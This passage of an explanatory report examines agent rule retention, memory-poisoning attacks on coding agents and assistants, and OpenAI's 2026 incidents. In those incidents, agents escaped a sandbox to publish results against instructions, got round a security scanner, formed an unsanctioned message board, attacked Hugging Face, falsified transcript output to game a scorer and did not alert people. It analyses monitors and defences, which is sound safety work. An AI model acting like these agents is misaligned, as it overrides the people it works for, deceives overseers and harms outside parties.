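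Users also give rules in passing and never save them to a file. To preserve these rules, Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message, copy any lasting rule to a separate list and add the list after the summary. This kept 90 to 95 percent of rules in three sets of long conversations. When given two answers to choose from, models then picked the compliant one 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent, which is close to guessing. Such a list also needs a way to remove rules that the user has withdrawn, or the agent will keep receiving them.

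Reloading a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it, because the model may give more weight to something else. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even after the user had repeated the rule. The agent may have given more weight to the summary, which still described a clean-up in progress, than to the instruction to wait, or it may have taken "continue" as approval. Chen's rules were easier to apply because they prohibited an action outright, while an approval rule requires the model to judge whether approval has been given.

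### Permissions that the model can't change

Enforced permissions avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the model interprets a rule. If an agent's database account can't delete records, the agent can't delete them through that account, whatever its summary contains. None of these three studies tested enforced permissions, so the case for them rests on how they work.

The restriction has to cover every route to the action. Yue's agent worked through terminal commands, so removing a "delete email" tool would not have been enough if its login still allowed deletion. A login that could only read mail would have been safer. A hook in a coding harness likewise gives little protection if the agent can edit it or get the same result with a different command.

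Yue wanted the agent to delete some emails eventually, so a permanent ban on deletion would have kept it from doing the job. The harness should instead have shown her a fixed list of emails and deleted only those, after she approved the list outside the chat. Approval for deletions in general would have been too broad, since an agent could show ten emails and then delete hundreds. The stop control should also work outside the conversation, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on how the user phrases the order or whether the model follows it.

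Software can't enforce every rule this way. A harness could enforce ProgramBench's ban on internet use by cutting the connection, but it can't as easily check whether an implementation is original. Many instructions about how to work also require judgement, so developers will still have to reload these instructions as text and check whether the agent followed them.

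## Text planted in memory that misdirects later sessions

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory, such as a false rule, to misdirect later sessions. The agent reads untrusted text, such as an email, a web page or a comment in someone else's code, and stores part of it as a note. A later session loads the note and treats it as something the user or the project has already decided.

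*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely implies the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a user preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

### One session reads the text and another acts on it

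An ordinary prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that a model follows as if the user had written it. The hostile text and the harmful action are in the same transcript, so an investigator can trace the action back to the text. After memory poisoning, the transcript of the harmful session may show only that the agent loaded a note and followed it. The hostile text is in an earlier session's transcript, which the harness may already have deleted.

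*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two attacks on websites. In reflected cross-site scripting, malicious code affects only the response to the request that carried it. In stored cross-site scripting, the site saves the code and serves it to later visitors too.

The harmful session can also look like a success. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw that add a step to a legitimate task, such as copying an email to an outside address. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, whenever an attack succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task, so a supervisor who checked only whether the email had gone out would have found nothing wrong.

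An agent can also write misleading notes itself. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that an early version of the model left notes for future instances of itself in a test. The card attributed this to the model's readiness to follow harmful system prompts, which it said Anthropic had largely corrected in the released model.

### A poisoned memory in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco developed an attack, which they call MemoryTrap, that takes over Claude Code's memory. In their demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. Installing a package can run a script, which is a normal feature of npm, the JavaScript package manager. The script in the demonstration overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed other settings so that the planted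 text would survive a restart and turning memory off wouldn't help.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude recommended a source file that would be committed to git, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning. Cisco published this as a demonstration and didn't measure how often the attack works.

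The attack worked partly because the version of the harness Cisco tested loaded the notes into the system prompt, the instructions that shape how the model responds. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The fix was already out by 14 April 2026, when Help Net Security published *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler of the Cisco team.

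This repair makes a planted note less authoritative but doesn't stop a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and intentionally lets scripts running as that user change settings and memories. It also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls the change the right fix for the path the team found, but asks how many other tools still trust stored text by default.

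Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because a script with the user's rights could steal the key instead. But a poisoned memory gives the attacker more than a single theft does, because the agent may write insecure code in unrelated projects, and deleting the package doesn't remove the memory.

In Cisco's demonstration, the script wrote the notes without the model choosing to save anything. *Windsurf*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, shows an agent saving a planted memory itself. A comment in a source file led Cascade, the agent in the Windsurf code editor, to do this without asking the user. The researcher reported the problem to Windsurf on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer further questions, so the researcher published the finding after three months. Windsurf then promised fixes without giving a date.

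### How much access the attacker needs

Early attacks needed more access than Windsurf's attacker had. AgentPoison (2024) required direct access to the store the agent retrieves text from, and MINJA (2025) required several exchanges with the agent, as Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues note in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). In their own experiment, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks an assistant to process. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations.

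Such an attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model then acts on it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

The researchers tested storage with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. Some of the memories concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and others were instructions to an agent, such as to upload files to an outside address. To test the later stages separately, they placed false memories in the store themselves. The last column below covers later tasks related to the planted memory.

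| Model | Stored false preferences or beliefs | Stored instructions for agent actions | Acted on a retrieved instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored the instructions, but it followed most of those that were already in its memory. When a separate program managed the memory, the chances for Claude were 5.5 percent for storage, 94 percent for retrieval and 60 percent for use:

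0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03

This matches the lowest combined rate the researchers report for agent actions, 3 percent. The highest was 66 percent. When the later task was unrelated to the planted memory, combined rates were at most 5 percent.

The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. They also tried the attack by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and it worked in 24 of 25 cases on each. They chose those cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that real products are vulnerable, but not how often the attack would typically work.

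Coding agents that keep their memory in project files may be harder to poison this way. Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex and found that outside text rarely made them overwrite their own memory files. Text that was already in those files could still misdirect current and future sessions. A user might introduce such text by copying a CLAUDE.md file from a public repository, as many developers do.

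The low overwrite rate is only modestly reassuring, because Gadgil and colleagues tried such attacks only in an initial exploration, while Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to refine theirs. Assistants also have a dedicated tool for saving facts about the user, which may make them more likely to save false ones.

### One planted entry over many sessions

Yang and colleagues tracked planted text through longer histories, giving agents sequences of 3 to 35 sessions in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. The attacker's only action was to place hostile text at the end of one tool result in the first session. The researchers compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna, first with simple attack text and then with text that another model had refined for each system.

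| Memory system | Later tasks affected, simple text | Later tasks affected, refined text | Sequences affected at least once, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 30% |

With the refined text, the agent acted on the attacker's goal in 4 to 26 percent of the sessions in which it first read the text. In all five systems, the rate was higher across later tasks. Someone who watched the first session closely would therefore usually have seen nothing wrong, even when the attack later succeeded.

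The attack was weaker when the memory already held other notes. The researchers filled each store with about 50 earlier conversations and ran mixed sequences that drew tasks from all four areas. The planted text then affected at most 5 percent of later tasks, and none in Letta, because it had to compete with other notes for retrieval. But a low rate per task can add up over a long project. In Memora, 45 percent of sequences still had at least one affected task.

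None of these tasks involved writing code, so it is uncertain how these rates would change for coding work. Coding agents read a lot of outside text, including documentation, bug reports and other people's packages, but their tests may catch some kinds of bad advice.

### Whether rewriting removes a bad entry or spreads it

A memory system can drop hostile text when it saves a session or when it retrieves facts for the agent. Mem0 has a model extract facts from each session and saves only those. Some trace of the simple attack text remained in its memory in 61 percent of sequences, compared with at least 98 percent in the other four systems. But the extraction wasn't a security check, and refined attack text raised Mem0's figure to 77 percent. Graphiti stores more of the original session but gives the agent only short facts drawn from it. In one banking sequence that Yang and colleagues inspected,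 the store contained the hostile text word for word, but the facts the agent received left it out.

If an agent follows a planted note, its memory may record what it did, and that record becomes another entry that supports the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues found such entries in all five systems. Of the later retrievals that included any of the refined attack text, 37 to 63 percent included a copy or a rewritten entry, depending on the system. The researchers had kept retrieved notes out of the records that went back into memory, so simple recopying doesn't explain the new entries. They suggest that several agreeing entries may make the instruction look like an established requirement.

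In Help Net Security, Habler describes a similar problem that he calls trust laundering. When an agent combines untrusted text with trusted text, the result looks like normal reasoning and is hard to trace. The combined note about skipping integration tests lost its source in much the same way, though nobody had planted it.

These experiments tested the processing that each memory system does after a session. They didn't test Anthropic's dreaming, which reviews many sessions at once. A dream could trace a planted note to the email it came from if its inputs include the transcript containing that email. It could also find five sessions in which the agent followed the note and record that behaviour as a pattern. The outcome depends partly on which transcripts the developer selects, so after a suspected attack the developer should include the session in which the note first appeared.

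### Checking what enters memory

Embrace The Red recommends that a tool suggest memories for the user to accept, as the coding agents Devin and Manus do. The user can then reject hostile text before it is stored, but has to give some attention to every note. This also works badly if the approval prompt shows only the note and not its source. For example, a note saying that invoice exports also go to a backup server looks routine unless the user can see that it came from a stranger's web page.

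Copilot instead lets a repository's owners review memories after they are saved. This takes less work per note, but agents can use a bad memory before anyone reviews it.

Another approach is to instruct the model not to form memories from outside documents. With an instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues refined using an automated method, GPT-5.4 stored none of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.4 percent. The models still saved what users directly asked them to remember. But when the attacker adapted the text to the defence, the share that Kimi K2.6 stored rose from 6.2 to 64.6 percent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not fully cover memory poisoning. It adds that saving and retrieving a lot helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

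### Storing a claim without letting it guide actions

A read-only store protects its contents however convincing the hostile text is. But a person has to keep the store up to date, and the agent can't add anything it learns. The protection is weaker on a developer's own machine, since a script with the user's rights, like the one in Cisco's demonstration, can usually make a file writable again.

Ma and colleagues let the agent keep learning but limit what it may do with new claims. To measure how much influence a stored note has by default, they first put a harmless writing convention into OpenClaw's memory. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks where the user hadn't asked for it. A direct instruction from the user stopped this, while a general policy in memory against unrequested additions reduced it to 4 of 30.

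Their system, ZoneClaw, divides memory into three zones. The user writes a policy zone that the agent can't change. A trusted zone contains facts that the agent may act on, and an untrusted zone contains claims from outside together with their sources. Four processes share the work:

- The observer reads outside text and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't take outward actions.
- The gatekeeper may move a claim to the trusted zone if the policy or existing trusted memory supports it.
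- The planner and the executor do the user's task without seeing the untrusted zone.

In the invoicing example, the observer could record that an email contained a request for copies of all invoices. The gatekeeper would pass that claim to the executor only if it found support for it in text the attacker couldn't edit.

Across four kinds of attack and four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence and in 6 of 480 with the ZoneClaw defence. With ZoneClaw, agents still completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 trials. No attack succeeded in 30 further trials where attackers adapted to the defence, but Ma and colleagues claim only that ZoneClaw resists some attackers who adapt.

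The design has drawbacks for coding agents. Much of what they need to know comes from outside, such as a library's new way of handling dates, and trusted memory may not yet contain anything that confirms it. The agent would then have to wait for a person or do without. The gatekeeper can also make mistakes, since it is a language model. The prototype separates the processes through their prompts and tool permissions, not through the operating system, so a fault in that setup could give the executor access to the untrusted zone.

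### Tracing and removing what got through

Recording the source of each memory makes a bad entry easier to trace, but it doesn't establish that an agent should obey the entry. Copilot's citation checks can catch a claim that the code contradicts, but if an attacker's text is in the repository, such as in a copied package, a memory that cites it could pass the check. A useful record would also identify who wrote the source and whether that person may set rules for the project.

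Expiry limits the damage from entries that agents stop using. But agents can renew a Copilot memory that seems useful, so a plausible planted entry could last well beyond 28 days. A limit that agents can't extend would prevent this, but it would also delete good notes that nobody has reviewed.

Rolling the memory store back to an earlier version removes every later entry, including unrecognised copies of the hostile text. Deleting only the original note leaves those copies in place, and Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in text derived from it. But to roll back, a developer has to know when the hostile text first entered the store, and will also lose the legitimate notes made since. Help Net Security quotes Habler's advice to prepare for rapid quarantine of corrupted data, which would stop new sessions from loading the suspect store while people look for that date.

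With the session records that Managed Agents keeps, a developer can restore the memory store to an earlier state, add back the good notes after checking them, and list the sessions that loaded the bad note, but someone still has to review the code those sessions wrote.

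## OpenAI's long-running agents, monitored live and investigated afterwards

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents went beyond their instructions without any outside attacker misleading them. One involved an internal model that employees used for very long tasks, and OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that can pause a session while the agent is working. In the other, agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators later had to reconstruct what happened from the agents' records.

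### Results published against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Only a limited group of employees could use the model, and OpenAI monitored what it did.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement to the training method. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the contest asks participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, even though its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, was meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier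 models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Slack instruction was still in the model's context window. The model may have lost the instruction, as agents do after compaction, or it may have had both instructions and followed the wrong one. Reloading the Slack instruction would help only if the model had lost it.

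OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time.

### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. Suppose an agent working on the invoicing service reads customer records, compresses a file and uploads a test report. Each step may be routine, but if the compressed file contains the records and goes out with the report, the agent has leaked customer data.

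In a real case that OpenAI describes, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model rearranged its work so that the scanner no longer found anything to block. A sequence like this can produce an outcome that nobody would have approved, even if no single step looks alarming.

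The model wrote openly, in both its comments and its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Anyone who read the session, including the user, would have understood this, while the scanner looked only for a certain kind of text. The case is good evidence against relying on narrow filters, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would do against a model that concealed its aims.

### A monitor that can pause the session

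After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads a session's full sequence of actions, or trajectory, as it grows. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

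OpenAI was already monitoring its coding agents with a system disclosed in March. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system covered OpenAI's standard internal deployments. After each session ended, the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine the agent's tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people for review. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (AINews) reports that the system covered tens of millions of interactions, but calls the monitoring "real-time". Tarre's account of monitoring after each session is more specific and fits better with the July post, which presents the ability to pause a session as part of a new system.

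That power matters for actions that people can't undo. A review at the end of the NanoGPT session could have found the forbidden submission, but only after it was public. The March figure measures how much the monitor read, so it doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

After a pause, the user who receives the alert still has to judge whether the agent should continue. That user usually wants the task finished and may be tempted to approve whatever the agent was doing, especially after too many false alarms. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

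To help users make these decisions, OpenAI also gave them better ways to inspect long sessions, with views of the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. These views are more useful than an alert alone because an agent's latest action may make sense only to someone who knows what it did hours earlier.

OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, after finding that its models were worse at this. It reports that the training kept the model aligned for longer. But it publishes no measurements, so it is unclear how much longer the model now follows an instruction or how much of the improvement came from better memory.

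### Replaying the failures

OpenAI tested the safeguards by rebuilding a few of the environments where the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. Models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly, so the model might not have repeated its earlier behaviour even without the safeguards. The replay also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about and had used to design its new evaluations, so a different kind of failure could be harder to catch.

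OpenAI describes three of the misses, which at least lets readers judge its idea of low severity:

- The model started a second coding agent with an option that turns off approvals, although it could have done the same work without that option.
- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, it logged in to its owner's other running machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to machines belonging to other employees, but failed.
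- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

The last two cases were harmless partly by luck. A scale based on what the agent tried to do would probably rank them higher than one based on the result, and would be a better guide to what might happen next time.

OpenAI restored limited access after the test. When it published the post on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

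### A shared memory that nobody designed

On the same day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI was measuring the models' full abilities, so it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. An internal research model trained to be highly persistent accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI describes this research model in similar terms to the one in the July post, but they may be different models.

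Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone. But the sandboxes all used Artifactory, an internal service from which agents could install software packages. Some agents noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages in folder names, which worked as a memory although nobody had designed them to.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, conducted the investigation jointly.

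The agents used the board for many of the same purposes as the stores that developers build. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started it, and with far more computing budget left. The new agent asked for notes, and the first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. The file was a written handover much like Anthropic's progress file, but no developer had asked for it or knew that it existed.

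Other agents backed up their notes on the board because their containers, the environments they ran in, sometimes reset to an earlier state. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

The agents also created mailboxes and rules for putting work on hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages, but found a case where an agent seemed to act on one without checking the signature.

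Agents also spread a mistake through the board. After reading the benchmark's research paper, agents came to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. The founder repeated the belief in messages to its successor, and for days hundreds of agents looked for ways to get past the nonexistent check. Because agents shared their notes, the mistake could affect the work of those that had never seen the paper.

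### Warnings before the attack

Some people had seen agents using such boards. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. Staff and security tools detected signs of trouble several times after that.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the service for messages |
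| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic took the service down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the attack |

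Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have stopped the tests, didn't know about the board or understand its significance in early July.

OpenAI's main system for reading agents' reasoning also wasn't aimed at these runs. According to the technical report, it had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research and evaluation. The agents with the fewest safeguards were therefore among those the system monitored least closely.

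### Why clearing the board didn't end it

The rebuild on 6 July cut off the agents' access to the old messages. Evaluations resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents had created a new board. The research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board, which may explain why they created a new one so quickly. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had left notes in shared systems as a form of external memory, that other agents had found the notes and begun to collaborate, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

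If that explanation is right, the habit was stored in the model itself. Rolling back a memory store removes bad notes, but not a habit the model learned while those notes were there.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found digital keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. This model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but differed in the final stages of its training. One model's agents could therefore use what another model's agents had left behind, even though nobody had set up a shared memory for them.

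### The records investigators had

OpenAI and the three outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists them at 37 and 91 pages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data and question its researchers.

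The investigators worked mainly from two records. One was a copy of the board, made on 20 July, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning.

At first the investigators had far fewer transcripts, about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this set left out, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

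On the final visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's location. The investigators then tried to trace 100 random messages to transcripts in the enlarged collection. They found the exact actions that produced 93 of them and identified the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, although the transcripts contained only a little over 90 percent of it. Some transcripts ended early, and container resets had erased parts of others.

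The test was possible because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. With only the 285 transcripts, the investigators could not easily have learned that they were missing most of what happened.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which made it hard to tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated when the actions in between had happened. They checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases, but the order of closely spaced events remains uncertain.

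### AI agents reading other agents' transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents searched the full collection for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a person, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

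The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They were also sometimes too generous to the agents they analysed. In one session, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't point out that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it noted in the agent's defence that other agents on the board had approved the submission.

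Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to examine the evidence, was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Repeating some of the searches with another company's model would have been a useful check.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labelled every motive each one expressed.

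| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts were the main motive for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and said the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating, and this is better supported than any exact ranking of their motives.

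In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but these unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. An agent with days to spend on a task it can't complete has the time and a reason to look for other ways to pass.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused to take part, but of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

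None of the agents alerted a person. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some agents raised their concerns on the board instead. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects agents to report one another. The agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings and may have treated requests on the board as instructions, but the investigators couldn't test that explanation.

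### What the agents' reasoning can and can't establish

Much of the evidence about motive comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The traces were unusually revealing in this case because many agents wrote plainly that they were cheating.

The traces also helped expose false entries in the transcripts. Because agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some developed ways to falsify the command output shown there. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's reasoning confirmed that the trick had worked. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests.

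OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with false results in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may have meant training runs or a different set of logs. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't treat a test result in a transcript as proof that the test passed if the agent could have interfered with the software that reported the result.

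The agents wrote their reasoning traces in a compressed shorthand, and the investigators sometimes couldn't tell what a passage meant, even with the surrounding text. Outside readers see less of the reasoning, because OpenAI allowed the report to quote only 30 raw passages, and the report paraphrases the rest of its examples.

The agents may also have been frank because they didn't expect the scorer to look at their reasoning. The investigators suggest that this could be a result of training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there. If so, a model that had learned to expect its reasoning to be read might not be frank.

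What the traces leave out is even harder to interpret. The searches found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, as opposed to automated checks. That is mildly reassuring, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it, and the searches relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Questions the investigation left open

The investigators couldn't rule out that some agents had altered their transcripts more skilfully or had deleted messages from the board. They saw no successful deletions, but agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. Some agents had also communicated through other channels, which the copy didn't include. Nobody could explain why a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

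The investigators also could not experiment with the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from testing whether the model would have behaved differently if, for example, all its tasks had been solvable.

The agreed scope of the investigation didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the warnings. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the reports' account of the earlier boards relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

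OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the findings on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent, although they admit they wondered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

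### Catching one agent or understanding the group

A live monitor can work with an incomplete record, but it needs information about what the user has allowed, access to the agent's actions soon after they happen and a way to stop the session. An investigator can wait weeks for the data but needs much more of it, including reliable times, the identity of each agent and some assurance that nobody has changed the record.

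When agents share a store, a monitor that reads one session at a time covers only part of what they do together. On 11 July, for example, an agent read files that other agents had taken from Hugging Face and placed in a public dataset. It never contacted the compromised servers itself, so someone who saw only that session might have thought the agent was downloading ordinary public data.

On the other hand, a large group gives a monitor many chances to catch somebody. If a monitor has a probability *q* of flagging each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it misses all *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a detection rate of only 1 percent and 700 agents:

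0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

If sessions were independent, the monitor would miss the whole group less than once in a thousand times. Real sessions aren't, because copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a monitor that overlooks one may overlook them all. Still, these agents' aims were open enough that catching at least one agent seems a realistic goal.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its preliminary tests also suggest that Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it examined. Both results come from looking back at a known incident, and OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The auto-review result suggests that checking single actions is worthwhile, even though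 it can miss harmful sequences.

On 27 June, the run continued even though responders had already found an improvised board and traced it to the evaluation. OpenAI's new rules are meant to make pausing the default. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

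To understand what a group of agents is doing, a monitor also has to watch the places where they can leave text for one another. Before the rebuild, many agents shared a login for Artifactory, so it was hard to tell from the service alone which agent had written what. Investigators could identify who had written on the July board only by searching the transcripts. If each agent had its own login and the service recorded every read and write, a monitor could see that hundreds of supposedly separate agents were opening the same folder, and responders would know which sessions to stop.

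## Logs and checkpoints that let a person audit an agent

The Hugging Face investigators could estimate how much they were missing because two systems had recorded the same events separately. Most teams have no second record like this, only git, a task list, the agent's notes and perhaps a transcript, most of which the agent can write to. Anthropic's Managed Agents, the hosted service that offers dreaming, adds a log that the agent doesn't control.

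### How Managed Agents keeps the log apart from the agent

Anthropic originally ran each agent in a single container, which held the session record, the harness and the files the agent was editing. When a container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but the container often held a customer's data too. Anthropic concluded that it essentially couldn't debug these sessions.

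Anthropic now keeps three parts separate: the harness, the sandbox where Claude runs code and edits files, and the session, which is an append-only log of everything that happened.

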